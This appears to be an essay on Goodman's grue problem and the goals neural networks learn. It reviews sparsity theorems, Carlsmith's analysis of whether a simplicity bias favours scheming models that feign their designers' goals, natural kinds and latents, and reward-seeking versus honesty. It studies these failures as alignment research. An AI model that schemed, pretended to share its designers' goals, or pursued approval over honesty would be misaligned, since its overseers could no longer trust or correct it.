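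This is a real asymmetry between green and grue, but it depends on which instruments exist and how they behave. Any claim about how they will behave after 2040 is itself a prediction from past cases. Scorzato accepts much of this. He describes the line between direct and derived measurements as largely conventional, and says he is identifying the assumptions behind scientists' choices without claiming to explain why those choices must be right.

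Those assumptions need not hold for a neural network, because its designers choose its inputs. A language model receives the year in its prompt as a few exact symbols, like the rest of its input. No uncertain clock is involved, so a goal that switches with the year may not need any additional measurement. The proposal also doesn't help with correlated proxies, since people can measure redness at least as directly as they can recognize a door.

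### The red pixel

Valiant's theorem assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. In 2011, Aaronson called this the theorem's most serious drawback. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) returns to the problem, beginning with a network that learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. In every training photo, the top-left pixel happens to be red. The network then gets a photo in which that pixel is yellow.

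Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The designers want the network to learn $x$. It might instead learn $x$ XOR $y$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1.

| Photo | $x$ | $y$ | $x$ XOR $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog, red pixel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat, yellow pixel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, yellow pixel | 1 | 1 | 0 |

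The two rules agree on every training photo and disagree on every photo with a yellow pixel, where the XOR rule labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats. A network can represent either rule about equally easily. The pixel's color plays the same role here as the date in Goodman's riddle.

Aaronson and colleagues propose preferring rules that depend on few features. They assume that the learner observes the world through $n$ distinct features, as people do through separate senses. A rule is *k-sparse* if its output depends on at most $k$ of them. When the features are the kind of stone and the time, "green" is 1-sparse because it depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" depends on both. Likewise, $x$ is 1-sparse, but $x$ XOR $y$ is not.

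Their main theorem gives a condition under which sparse rules keep working when the distribution changes. Let $f$ be the true rule and $h$ the learned one, both k-sparse, and let $A$ be the set of all features that at least one of them depends on. Draw

$$m \ge C \, \frac{d + k \log n}{\varepsilon} \, \log \frac{1}{\delta \varepsilon}$$

training examples. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every k-sparse rule $h$ that fits all the examples is right about at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of cases, both in the training distribution and in any other distribution that agrees with it on the features in $A$. All the other features can change in any way at all.

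In the formula, $C$ is a fixed constant whose value the theorem doesn't specify. The *VC-dimension* $d$ measures how flexible the rules are once the $k$ features are fixed. It is the largest number of cases that such rules can label in every possible way. The term $k \log n$ accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter. It grows slowly with the number of features, only doubling when that number goes from a thousand to a million.

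The proof starts from the fact that neither rule depends on anything outside $A$. How often the rules disagree therefore depends only on the distribution of the features in $A$. That distribution is the same in training and in use, so the limit on disagreement in training that follows from the older theory also holds in use.

The two distributions must agree on more than the features of the true rule. In the pixel example, the XOR rule gets every photo with a yellow pixel wrong even if cats and dogs are as common in use as in training, because it depends on a feature that has changed. An extended version of the theorem allows some change in $A$, as long as anything reasonably common in use was at least $r$ times as common in training. The number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to $1/r$. If the pixel was never yellow in training and is always yellow in use, $r$ is zero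 and there is no guarantee.

So the theorem establishes which changes a given rule will survive, but not which rule a learner will find. A learner can pick the XOR rule if it considers 2-sparse rules, but not if it considers only 1-sparse rules. The choice is also harder than the toy example suggests, because an image classifier receives pixels rather than a "cat" feature, and recognizing a cat takes many pixels. The intended rule might depend on 10,000 pixels and the deviant rule on 10,001, so a preference for sparsity has to be very precise to separate them.

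### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues tried the idea on 2024 US census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained simple statistical models on 81,451 Californians and tested them on 58,797 Texans, all in the 30 most common occupations. They turned the answers to the census questions into 711 columns of data, only 287 of which came from questions usually used to predict income.

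The method was logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the columns, with a penalty on the size of the weights. A strong penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so those columns don't affect the prediction. The researchers tried 17 penalty strengths, each on five random splits of the California data. Accuracy in the table is the average of two accuracies, one for people above $50,000 and one for people below.

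| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 52 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 102 | 87.5% | **86.8%** |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

In California, accuracy levels off at around 300 columns, while in Texas it peaks at about 100 and then falls. The California results alone give no reason to avoid the largest model, but in Texas it scores more than nine points below the best one.

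The researchers also found that denser models used columns whose distribution differed more between the two states, as one would expect from the theorem. They present this as an association, not a test of the theorem's condition. They compared the columns one at a time, but the condition concerns how the relevant columns vary together, and nobody knows which columns the true rule depends on.

The number of columns probably isn't the whole explanation either. In Texas, the score fell 1.4 points when the number of columns rose from 102 to 604, but 5.6 points when it rose from 672 to 702. Over that last stretch, the penalty became much weaker and hardly any columns were left to add. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, which may have caused much of the drop.

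### Recoding the pixel

Sparsity depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose the learner still receives $y$, but receives $u = x$ XOR $y$ in place of $x$. It loses no information, because $x = u$ XOR $y$. But the deviant rule is now just $u$, while the intended rule is $u$ XOR $y$, so a learner that prefers sparse rules will choose the deviant one. The theorem remains true but does not help here, because the intended rule is no longer 1-sparse.

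Aaronson and colleagues are aware that a different way of writing the hypotheses could make the XOR rule the natural one. They also give a version of their theorem that depends less on the choice of features. It is for rules of the form

$$f(x) = g(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a matrix that combines the $n$ features into $k$ weighted sums, and $g$ turns those sums into an answer. They call such a rule a *k-subspace junta*. Rotating the features, or mixing them in any other linear and reversible way, leaves $k$ unchanged. This is useful for neural networks, whose first layer often performs just such a mixing.

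It doesn't protect against this recoding, because XOR is not linear. In ordinary arithmetic $x$ XOR $y$ equals $x + y - 2xy$, and the product $xy$ is not a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$.

The more general version can even remove the intended rule's advantage. The sum $x + y$ is 0, 1 or 2, and the XOR rule outputs 1 exactly when the sum is 1, so it depends on a single weighted sum, just as $x$ does. If $g$ can be any function, the same is true of every rule about yes-or-no features, because weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on give each combination of features a different total.

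The theorem therefore needs some limit on $g$, and Aaronson and colleagues discuss several. Under the strictest natural one, $g$ can only test whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. No such test on $x$ and $y$ gives the XOR rule, so this limit admits the intended rule and excludes the deviant one when the original features are used, but does the reverse when the recoded features are used.

| Measure of simplicity | Features $x$ and $y$ | Features $u$ and $y$ |
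|---|---|---|
| Number of features | intended rule 1, deviant rule 2 | intended rule 2, deviant rule 1 |
| Number of weighted sums, any $g$ | both 1 | both 1 |
| One threshold on a weighted sum | admits only the intended rule | admits only the deviant rule |

A deep network could learn to use $u$ even though nobody feeds it $u$ as an input. Cameras produce pixels, and the coding of a particular network's inputs, which designers can look up, fixes the features at the first layer. But the network builds its own features in later layers from training photos in which $u$ and $x$ are always equal, so the original question of whether it uses $x$ or $u$ arises again there. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real networks favor one or the other.

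### What sparsity implies for goals

One can apply the theorem to goals by treating a goal as a rule that sorts outcomes into successes and failures. A grue-like goal usually depends on everything the intended goal depends on, plus whatever determines whether the switch has happened. For example, "reach the door" depends on whether something is a door, while "reach the door until 2040 and then stay away from it" also depends on the date. So a learner that prefers sparse goals will avoid most grue-like goals, provided its features are similar to ours.

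In the mazes where every door is red, however, sparsity can't separate "reach the door" from its correlated proxy, "reach red things", because each depends on one feature. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the proxy either, because the features that matter now include both being a door and being red, and their joint distribution changes as soon as a door is blue.

This can happen even when neither feature becomes more or less common. Suppose half the objects in training are red doors and half are gray walls. In deployment, half are still doors and half are still red, but color no longer depends on shape, so red doors, gray doors, red walls and gray walls each make up a quarter. An agent that targets red things instead of doors is now wrong about half of all objects. CoinRun is the same kind of case, because the coin was moved away from the right-hand end of the level.

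Sparsity can also favor the wrong goal. In the game with monsters and shields, the designers wanted the agent to prefer shields only when monsters were present, but "prefer shields" depends on fewer features.

The theorem suggests that if researchers could work out from a network's parameters which features its goal depends on, they would know which changes in the network's circumstances could make it go wrong, without having to list every rival goal.

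### Is the intended goal simple for a system that knows what it is?

Everything so far compares goals as if each had to be described from scratch. But an advanced system already has concepts for many things, including things its designers care about. Carlsmith considers this situation when he asks whether a preference for simplicity would favor scheming.

He distinguishes several meanings of "simple". One is the length of a program that does what the network does. This length depends on the language chosen, and he doubts that an analysis like this can safely ignore the constant by which lengths may differ between languages. Another is the number of parameters the network itself uses. He prefers this measure because it needs no outside language and because training could plausibly favor simplicity in this sense, since a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other tasks. He warns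 against using "simple" to mean just "probable to begin with", which makes it trivially true that simple hypotheses are more probable.

If the designers' goal is complicated, a schemer with a crude long-term goal might seem much simpler. Carlsmith first estimates the most parameters that a crude goal could save. He supposes that a model has a trillion parameters, that at most 1 percent of them store concepts about as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Honesty then takes at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model.

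Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty too. It has to understand what its designers want in order to pretend to want it. The saving therefore depends on how many extra parameters it takes to make a concept the system's goal once the system has the concept. Some writers picture this as a *pointer*, an instruction like "go for that", which refers to a concept stored elsewhere. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be a more complicated concept, but for someone who understands both, pursuing it doesn't obviously take more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

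*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* makes a similar point with *Hamlet*. The full text is long and a compressed file is shorter, but the phrase "Text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who has memorized the play or knows where to find a copy. The paper proposes replacing absolute simplicity with accessibility, meaning how short a pointer can be given all the information the learner already has. By this standard, "what the designers want" may be a very simple goal for a system that models its designers well, even if a full description of what they want would be extremely long.

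Pointers may still differ in length. If the system stores its concepts in something like a numbered list, a concept at position 15 takes fewer bits to point to than one at position 125,355. A schemer can have a wide range of goals, so training could select whichever has the shortest pointer. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument for scheming, but that the advantage is small. With $2^{50}$ concepts, about a million billion, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

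Whether 50 bits is small depends on how simplicity affects training. It is small if simplicity matters only because spare parameters are useful, since 50 more would be negligible among a trillion. But if the probability of a goal halves with every extra bit, as in Hubinger's calculation, 50 bits is a factor of $10^{15}$. It is also well within the few hundred bits by which Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to disagree, so the choice of language could reverse the result of such a calculation.

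Carlsmith has two further reasons for doubt. First, a strong preference for the shortest pointer would predict very odd goals. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a system trained to collect gold coins should end up with that goal, which he finds hard to believe. Second, if concepts that were important in training are easier to point to, this would also help the intended goal, which is one of those concepts.

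The other reason is that there is no true goal for the system to get right, unless some form of moral realism is correct. If training favors simple functions because patterns in the real world tend to be simple, this explains why training produces good predictions, but not why it should favor simple goals. Carlsmith compares favoring simple goals to preferring a simple morality out of habit, without believing that there are any moral facts. He concludes that schemers can probably have somewhat simpler goals than other systems, but that the difference may be very small.

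The same reasoning weakens the case for the intended goal. If "what the designers want" is a short pointer for a system that models its designers, then so are "what the designers say they want" and "what the designers will approve of". None of these mentions a date or contains a switch, and in most training cases all of them call for the same behavior. They call for different behavior when the designers approve of something they would not want if they understood it better, and in those cases the training reward follows their approval.

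## Natural kinds and human concepts

Measures of simplicity depend on a choice of vocabulary. But if the world has divisions of its own, some vocabularies match them better than others, and the choice is not arbitrary. W. V. O. Quine gave this kind of answer to Goodman in 1969, arguing that a projectible predicate picks out a *natural kind*, a grouping that reflects real similarities and so supports prediction.

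The metal zinc is a good example of a natural kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008). Trajan's Column, the number two and Julius Caesar form an arbitrary set, and studying Caesar reveals nothing about the number two. On Quine's view, green emeralds support predictions about other emeralds because they really are alike. Two grue emeralds may be less alike, since one can be green and the other blue.

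Quine admitted that similarity is hard to define. Counting shared properties doesn't work if every set of things counts as a property, because any two things then share endlessly many. He thought people have an innate sense of similarity, and he gave an evolutionary reason to trust it. Ancestors whose sense of similarity matched real regularities made better predictions, so more of them survived and had children.

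Quine's appeal to natural selection doesn't fully answer Goodman, because all the selection that shaped human perception happened before 2040. Ancestors whose sense of likeness was due to switch from green to blue in 2040 would have found the same food and escaped the same predators as ancestors without the switch. Natural selection, like training, acts only on behavior in past cases. Anyone confident that it didn't produce such a switch is already relying on a judgment about which mechanisms are likely. Quine accepted this kind of circularity because he didn't think philosophers had to justify induction before relying on science.

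He also expected scientists to correct the innate sense of likeness. Things of the same color look alike, but physicists find no deep similarity among them. Zoologists can ask how recently two animals had a common ancestor instead of how alike they are.

### Natural properties

David Lewis gave a more exact account of what the world contributes. In one sense of "property", there is a property for every set of things, and these properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics*). Lewis thought philosophers also need a much smaller class of *natural* properties, which account for real resemblances and causal powers. He expected physicists to discover the most natural ones.

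Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, uses perfectly natural properties to define laws of nature. On his account, laws are the regularities in the system of truths that best combines simplicity with information. But anyone can make a system trivially simple by inventing a predicate that stands for all of it, as in Scorzato's $\Xi = 0$. Lewis therefore requires the basic words in the axioms to refer only to perfectly natural properties. The same rule would determine which language to use for measuring description length.

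In *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, Bradley (2020) applies the idea to probability. Suppose someone examines two emeralds, the first before *t* and the second after. The table gives three ways of assigning probabilities in advance.

| First emerald, second emerald | All equal | Favoring one color | Favoring one word in the grue language |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
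| green, blue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| blue, green | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| blue, blue | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Chance that the second is green if the first is** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/3** |

If every possible sequence of emerald colors is equally probable, seeing a green emerald gives us no evidence about the color of the next one. Giving uniform sequences higher probability makes learning possible, but only if uniformity is defined in the right vocabulary. If it is defined in terms of grue, seeing a green emerald makes the next one less likely to be green. Bradley proposes giving higher probability to hypotheses that describe the world as uniform in its fundamental properties.

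In later work, Carnap suggested that the basic concepts should be those tied to the senses, such as colors for sight. Bradley objects that someone who suddenly grew infrared receptors would then have to change their prior probabilities about the world for no good reason. The same objection applies to letting a network's input format determine which hypotheses it should treat as probable.

Like "grue", "green" is not a fundamental property. Pruss (2021), in *Naturalness and induction*, notes that an object is green, roughly, if the light it emits or reflects has a pronounced peak at a wavelength of about 540 nanometers, and that even this is too simple. A red LED can be white by reflected light when it is off, so a full definition needs some account of normal conditions. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* distinguishes properties that are natural in Lewis's metaphysical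 sense from those that people may project without prior evidence that they are projectible. Colors are easy to project but are not very natural metaphysically. Honesty and helpfulness are even further from fundamental physics, so an argument that relies on fundamental properties barely applies to the goals designers usually have in mind.

### Leaving the choice to science

One could drop the demand for fundamental properties and use whatever kinds the successful sciences recognize. Hatef (2024) defends this approach in *Projectibility and Science*. He distinguishes entrenchment in language (Goodman's solution) from entrenchment in human cognition (Quine's) and entrenchment in the world, which a predicate has when it corresponds to part of the world's structure. Scientists are the natural people to ask about entrenchment in the world. They also have a better idea of likeness than the intuitive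 one, because they can use their theories to discover that things that look alike are different underneath.

The obvious worry is circularity, because science itself relies on induction and scientists therefore need projectible predicates before they can find any. One reply is that copper is uniform in its conductivity, so a single sample is enough to learn that all copper conducts electricity, but this assumes that copper is a kind. Hatef answers that the case for the reality of scientific kinds rests on philosophical arguments for scientific realism, not on scientists' inductive methods. He concedes that the circularity returns if those arguments depend on induction, as the argument from the success of science may.

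Hatef also compares quarks with money. Scientists had to form the concept of a quark, but quarks exist whatever anyone thinks of them. Money exists only because people treat it as money. "What the designers want" is more like money, because it depends on the attitudes of particular people. Psychologists can still study what people want, even though it is not a mind-independent kind.

### Can a goal be a natural kind?

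A goal sorts outcomes into successes and failures, and the successes may or may not form a natural kind. Some philosophers require natural kinds to have sharp boundaries. Chlorine and argon meet this requirement because chlorine atoms have 17 protons, argon atoms have 18, and no atom has a number in between. The goal "make chlorine" therefore has a sharp boundary between success and failure, but "be honest" does not, because outright lies shade into selective emphasis.

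Richard Boyd's account, which he developed with biological species in mind, is more permissive. On his account, a kind is a family of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, and its boundaries may be vague. Honest statements might qualify as a kind because they tend to match what the speaker believes, to be consistent with one another and to hold up when checked, and the speaker's effort to report their beliefs helps to explain all three tendencies.

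Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, equates how natural a kind is with how projectible it is. Tigers support many predictions, while things discovered on a Tuesday support almost none. Jade is in between. It consists of two different minerals, but both are hard, inedible and suitable for making tools. By this standard, honesty may be fairly natural. But if being natural just means being projectible, we cannot explain why "green" is projectible by saying that it is natural.

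According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, some philosophers who believe in objective moral facts may regard goodness as a perfectly natural property. If they are right, "do what is good" would be as natural as a goal could be. Designers might still want something else, such as a system that follows instructions. Training could favor goodness only if goodness affected the reward.

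A more basic difficulty is that natural concepts help a learner predict the world, which gives it a reason to acquire them but not to want more of whatever they describe. Hydrogen is an excellent natural kind, yet Carlsmith found it hard to believe that training a system to collect gold coins would make it want to maximize hydrogen.

### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

A system can hardly aim at honesty in the human sense without a concept of honesty close to ours. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the conjecture that many kinds of minds, including humans and the AI systems people are likely to build, will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. Its defenders expect that an isolated group of people living among trees would invent a word for "tree", and that an alien observer would also recognize trees as a group.

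Critics ask whether an acorn, a seedling in a plastic bag, or a log without its bark counts as a tree. Cultures may disagree, and one person may answer differently on different days. Defenders reply that a cluster can be well defined without a sharp edge. The average height of a population and the spread around it are exact numbers, even if nobody can say precisely who is tall. To the extent that people can learn about trees in general by studying a few, "tree" corresponds to a real pattern.

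Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when concepts must carry over from one mind to another. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and their models give these observations the same probabilities. Each model also contains a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that explains how the observations are related. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of gas in a container, and Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is the temperature. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

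- **Mediation:** given $\Lambda$, the observations are independent. Once Alice knows the temperature, the molecules in one portion tell her nothing more about those in the other.
- **Redundancy:** each observation determines $\Lambda$ by itself. Alice can work out the temperature from either portion.

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable he uses, as long as his also satisfies mediation. The reasoning is short:

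1. Take any value of Bob's latent variable. Given that value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, by mediation.
2. Alice can calculate $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, and the two answers always agree, by redundancy.
3. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. So each value of Bob's latent variable goes with just one value of $\Lambda$.

Among the latent variables Alice could use that satisfy mediation, only natural ones are guaranteed to be functions of Bob's latent variable. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's concept to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of each observation, which is the redundancy condition.

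The theorem also holds approximately. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. Someone who sees the second batch of flips has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

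Assuming that Alice and Bob agree about the observations doesn't solve Goodman's problem. Suppose Alice thinks that all emeralds are green and Bob thinks that all emeralds are grue. If both observations are batches of emeralds examined before 2040, Alice and Bob agree about them, and Alice's "green" translates perfectly into Bob's "grue". The theorem doesn't apply if one batch comes from after 2040, because they disagree about that batch.

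The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Bob has a separate concept of temperature. His latent variable might be a complete record of every molecule in one portion of the gas, from which someone could calculate the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to prefer natural latents, because these carry the least information needed to account for the correlations between parts of the system, but they offer this as an intuition. They also note that a natural latent doesn't always exist, and nobody has shown that there is one for honesty or helpfulness.

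As evidence that minds converge, they point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible grouping of objects. They also cite work by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggesting that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations, and the success of merging models into one. Merging is weaker evidence because it usually combines fine-tuned versions of the same original model. Neuroscientists have found that image classifiers and the monkey visual cortex seem to pick out similar features at comparable stages of processing. This is better evidence of convergence because monkeys and networks do not share an origin or a training set, though it concerns vision and not values.

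### Features that people cannot see

Networks can also converge on concepts that people don't have. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a network make a mistake. In one well-known case, a change too slight for people to notice made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3 percent confidence. Images that fool one network often fool others with different designs and training images, and often produce the same wrong label. Researchers had first assumed that such errors were quirks of a particular network.

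In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Cameron Buckner discusses an explanation of adversarial examples by Ilyas and colleagues (2019). They trained networks only on adversarial images and found that the networks did well on new, ordinary images. When they instead trained networks on ordinary images stripped of the features people can't recognize, the networks were harder to fool but less accurate. Both results suggest that networks trained on unaltered images use real information about what the pictures show, in a form people can't recognize.

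Buckner uses this to question how much Quine's appeal to evolution can establish. The appeal gives people a practical reason to trust their own sense of likeness, but it doesn't rule out other predicates being just as projectible. What predicts well can therefore differ from what seems natural to people. The same images fool many networks, which is evidence that networks converge with one another, but also a reason not to assume that they converge on human concepts.

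Networks and people may differ less than the panda example suggests. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that looked like nonsense and asked them to guess which labels a computer would give the images. For most images, people guessed correctly more often than chance. Other researchers altered images in ways that could fool people who had limited time to look.

Buckner adds that some of the invisible features may be artifacts of how networks process images. A lens flare in a photograph is a similar artifact. It is a useful sign of a bright light, but the camera's lens creates it. He argues that researchers need a theory to tell such artifacts from real features that only machines can detect.

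The distinction matters less to a designer than to a scientist. A network could learn to pursue a feature of either sort because the feature accompanied the intended goal throughout training. The designers could not rule out such a correlated proxy the way they could rule out "reach red things", because they would not know which feature to vary.

### Human text as a source of entrenchment

Language models have a connection to human concepts that image classifiers lack. Goodman measured entrenchment by past use, and the text these models train on is largely a record of past use. A model that learns to predict this text must predict "green" where people write "green". "Grue" appears mostly in discussions of philosophy, usually as an example of a word that nobody should project. So even if a model lacks human senses and evolutionary history, it may pick up entrenched concepts from language.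 This could help explain the preference for "green" over "grue" that Scott Alexander sees in AI systems.

In an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith makes a similar point about motives. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to care about, but language models plausibly acquire concepts like helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early in training, before developers reward them for showing these qualities. He thinks this makes it more likely that human concepts will shape what the models want. He adds that when models behave badly, they have so far mostly pursued goals that people can recognize, such as completing a task or staying in operation.

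Carlsmith recognizes that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. He also notes that researchers who look inside networks are more likely to report the features they can interpret, which may make the networks seem more human than they are. He finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange if people really understood them. But he doesn't think strange motives are always dangerous. Image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses even though adversarial examples fool them, and a system with odd motives might likewise follow instructions safely in the cases it encounters.

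Human text is also full of patterns that designers don't want. People write about employees who work hard only while the boss is watching, and about allies who stay loyal until betrayal pays. Arvan's model, which tells the truth until a certain midnight, seems like a philosopher's invention only because of the date. Stories about people who are honest until they turn deceitful are very old. Inherited entrenchment may therefore count against switches at arbitrary dates but not against "behave well until you can get away with something else".

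### Extending a concept to new cases

Even if a model inherits the human concept of honesty and cares about it, human usage covers only the cases people have met, so someone or something still has to extend the concept to new ones. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares familiar uses of a concept to training data and unfamiliar uses to out-of-distribution cases. Philosophers extend concepts by revising general principles and judgments about particular cases in light of each other.

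He suspects that for some concepts, especially ethical ones, no way of extending them is objectively correct. Whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may depend on how one extends existing moral practices, and different methods may give different answers. People may still prefer one method because it is theirs, even if they cannot describe it. If so, teaching an AI system to extend ethical concepts is more like bringing it up in a particular culture than like teaching it physics, where any intelligent species might reach the same results.

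Natural kinds can't determine how to extend a concept if no extension is objectively right, and entrenchment can't determine it because past usage doesn't cover the new cases. A model might also learn people's words without learning their habits for applying those words to new cases. Carlsmith imagines a system with "schmonesty", a concept that largely overlaps with honesty but is extended by a slightly inhuman method. Such a system could behave like an honest one for a long time, even though "schmonesty" isn't obviously grue-like.

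His main example is manipulation. People can recognize brainwashing as manipulation, but they disagree about emotional rhetoric. The question of what counts as manipulation comes up constantly for a system that can predict how someone will respond to every possible wording. Asking the person may not help, because the system may predict a yes to one wording of the question and a no to another.

Carlsmith thinks a highly capable system will know how people would extend their concepts, but that making it disposed to extend them the same way is harder. He also thinks the worry is limited, because people can classify killing everyone, escaping from the developers' control or lying about one's motives as unwanted without subtle philosophy. A system with "schmonesty" could be safe if it agreed with people about cases like these. People also differ in how they would extend their own values, so the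 designers' intended goal may not be settled in some new cases.

### Reward and approval

Even a learner with exactly our concepts would have several natural goals available. A system might have two parts, a model that predicts what will happen and a critic, like the one in the CoinRun agent, that estimates future reward. Some alignment researchers argue that the natural abstraction hypothesis applies mainly to the model. Training makes the model match the world, so patterns in the world shape its concepts, but it makes the critic match the reward, so the critic will favor whatever predicts reward best.

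Suppose human raters reward a chatbot for statements they judge honest. The critic could learn to compare each statement with what the chatbot believes, or with what it expects the rater to believe.

| What the chatbot believes about the statement | What the rater thinks | Honest? | Matches the rater's beliefs? | Rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | yes | yes |
| true | false | yes | no | no |
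| false | true | no | yes | yes |
| false | false | no | no | no |

A chatbot's answer can be compared with the chatbot's own beliefs or with the rater's. Both comparisons predict the reward perfectly if the chatbot and the rater never disagree in training, but only the second does if they sometimes disagree. The second comparison is no more artificial than the first, since a system that talks with people needs to keep track of their beliefs anyway.

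One reply is that the critic works with the model's concepts, so if those are human concepts, the critic will tend to use them too. Another is that developers can now have language models judge behavior by detailed ethical criteria, which gives richer feedback than a rater's thumbs up. Both considerations make it more likely that the intended goal is among those a system could easily learn. But a model that understands honesty well enough to apply such criteria also understands what approval is and that the judge's verdict determines the reward.

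"Win approval" and "obtain reward" meet most of the standards that favor "green" over "grue" at least as well as "be honest" or "do what the designers want". People have used "approve" in successful predictions for as long as they have used "honest". Any mind that deals with people has a use for the concept of approval, so different learners are likely to converge on it. Reward is more sharply defined than helpfulness because the training program records it as a number, and it has the same role in every task.

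A preference for natural goals can therefore rule out most grue-like goals but still leave several ordinary rivals to the intended goal. Whether networks come to seek reward is an empirical question. To separate approval from honesty in training, designers need cases where the two conflict, and they must reward the honest answer in those cases. This is hardest when the designers can't tell which answer is honest.

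## What experiments show about the goals networks prefer

If a network has only a few possible inputs, researchers can measure directly which functions it prefers. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) did this with networks that take seven yes-or-no values and give a yes-or-no answer. The seven values can be combined in 128 ways, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

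In the main experiment, the researchers chose a target function and trained networks on its answers to 64 of the 128 inputs. The training data did not constrain the other 64 answers, so $2^{64}$ functions, about $2 \times 10^{19}$, fit it perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than chance on the remaining inputs.

### Separating the prior from the fit to the data

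The researchers first measured how likely the network was to compute each function before training. They gave its parameters random values, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. The share of trials that produced a function $f$ is an estimate of its prior probability, $P(f)$.

To measure how complex a function is, they wrote out its 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and calculated how far a standard compression method could shorten it. If $K(f)$ is the resulting complexity in bits, the prior roughly follows

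$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}.$$

Each extra bit of complexity halves the probability, as it does for programs on Hubinger's random tape. This measurement is a reason to expect reasoning about random tapes to apply to these small networks, at least. Belrose had previously seen no reason to expect it to apply to neural networks.

The training data come in through Bayes' rule, where $S$ stands for the training set:

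$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

The likelihood $P(S \mid f)$ of the training set $S$ is 1 if the function $f$ gives the right answer on every training example and 0 otherwise, and $P(S)$ is the same for every function. So the data rule out some functions, and the relative probabilities of the rest depend only on the prior, as with green and grue before 2040.

A function that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits all $m$ examples in a random training set with a probability of about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 5 percent of inputs has about a 4 percent chance of fitting them all, and one that is wrong on half has a 1 in $2^{64}$ chance. Mingard and colleagues combined these chances with the prior to predict how complex the functions learned by trained networks would be. They then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points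 with a form of stochastic gradient descent, and the predictions matched the main trends.

### Weakening the preference for simplicity

To test whether networks generalize well because they prefer simple functions, the researchers weakened that preference by drawing the starting parameters from a much wider range. The resulting networks still fit the training data perfectly, but they made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs when the target function was simple. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

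Even with the weakened preference, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, the $2^{20}$ functions with a complexity of 20 have the same total probability as the $2^{100}$ functions with a complexity of 100. If each bit instead divides the probability by $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74, the functions with a complexity of 100 are together 65,536 times as probable as those with a complexity of 20.

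When the researchers tested networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs, those with a weaker preference for simplicity again did worse on new images.

These results help explain why networks do well on new cases like those they trained on. The 64 test inputs came from the same small set as the training inputs, and the task did not change between training and testing. The networks were also tiny, and Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the training procedure introduces.

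With the stronger preference for simplicity, the function that networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. This is less encouraging for designers, because if the intended goal is more complicated than a rival that fits the same data, such a preference favors the rival.

### Simple rules and conspicuous features

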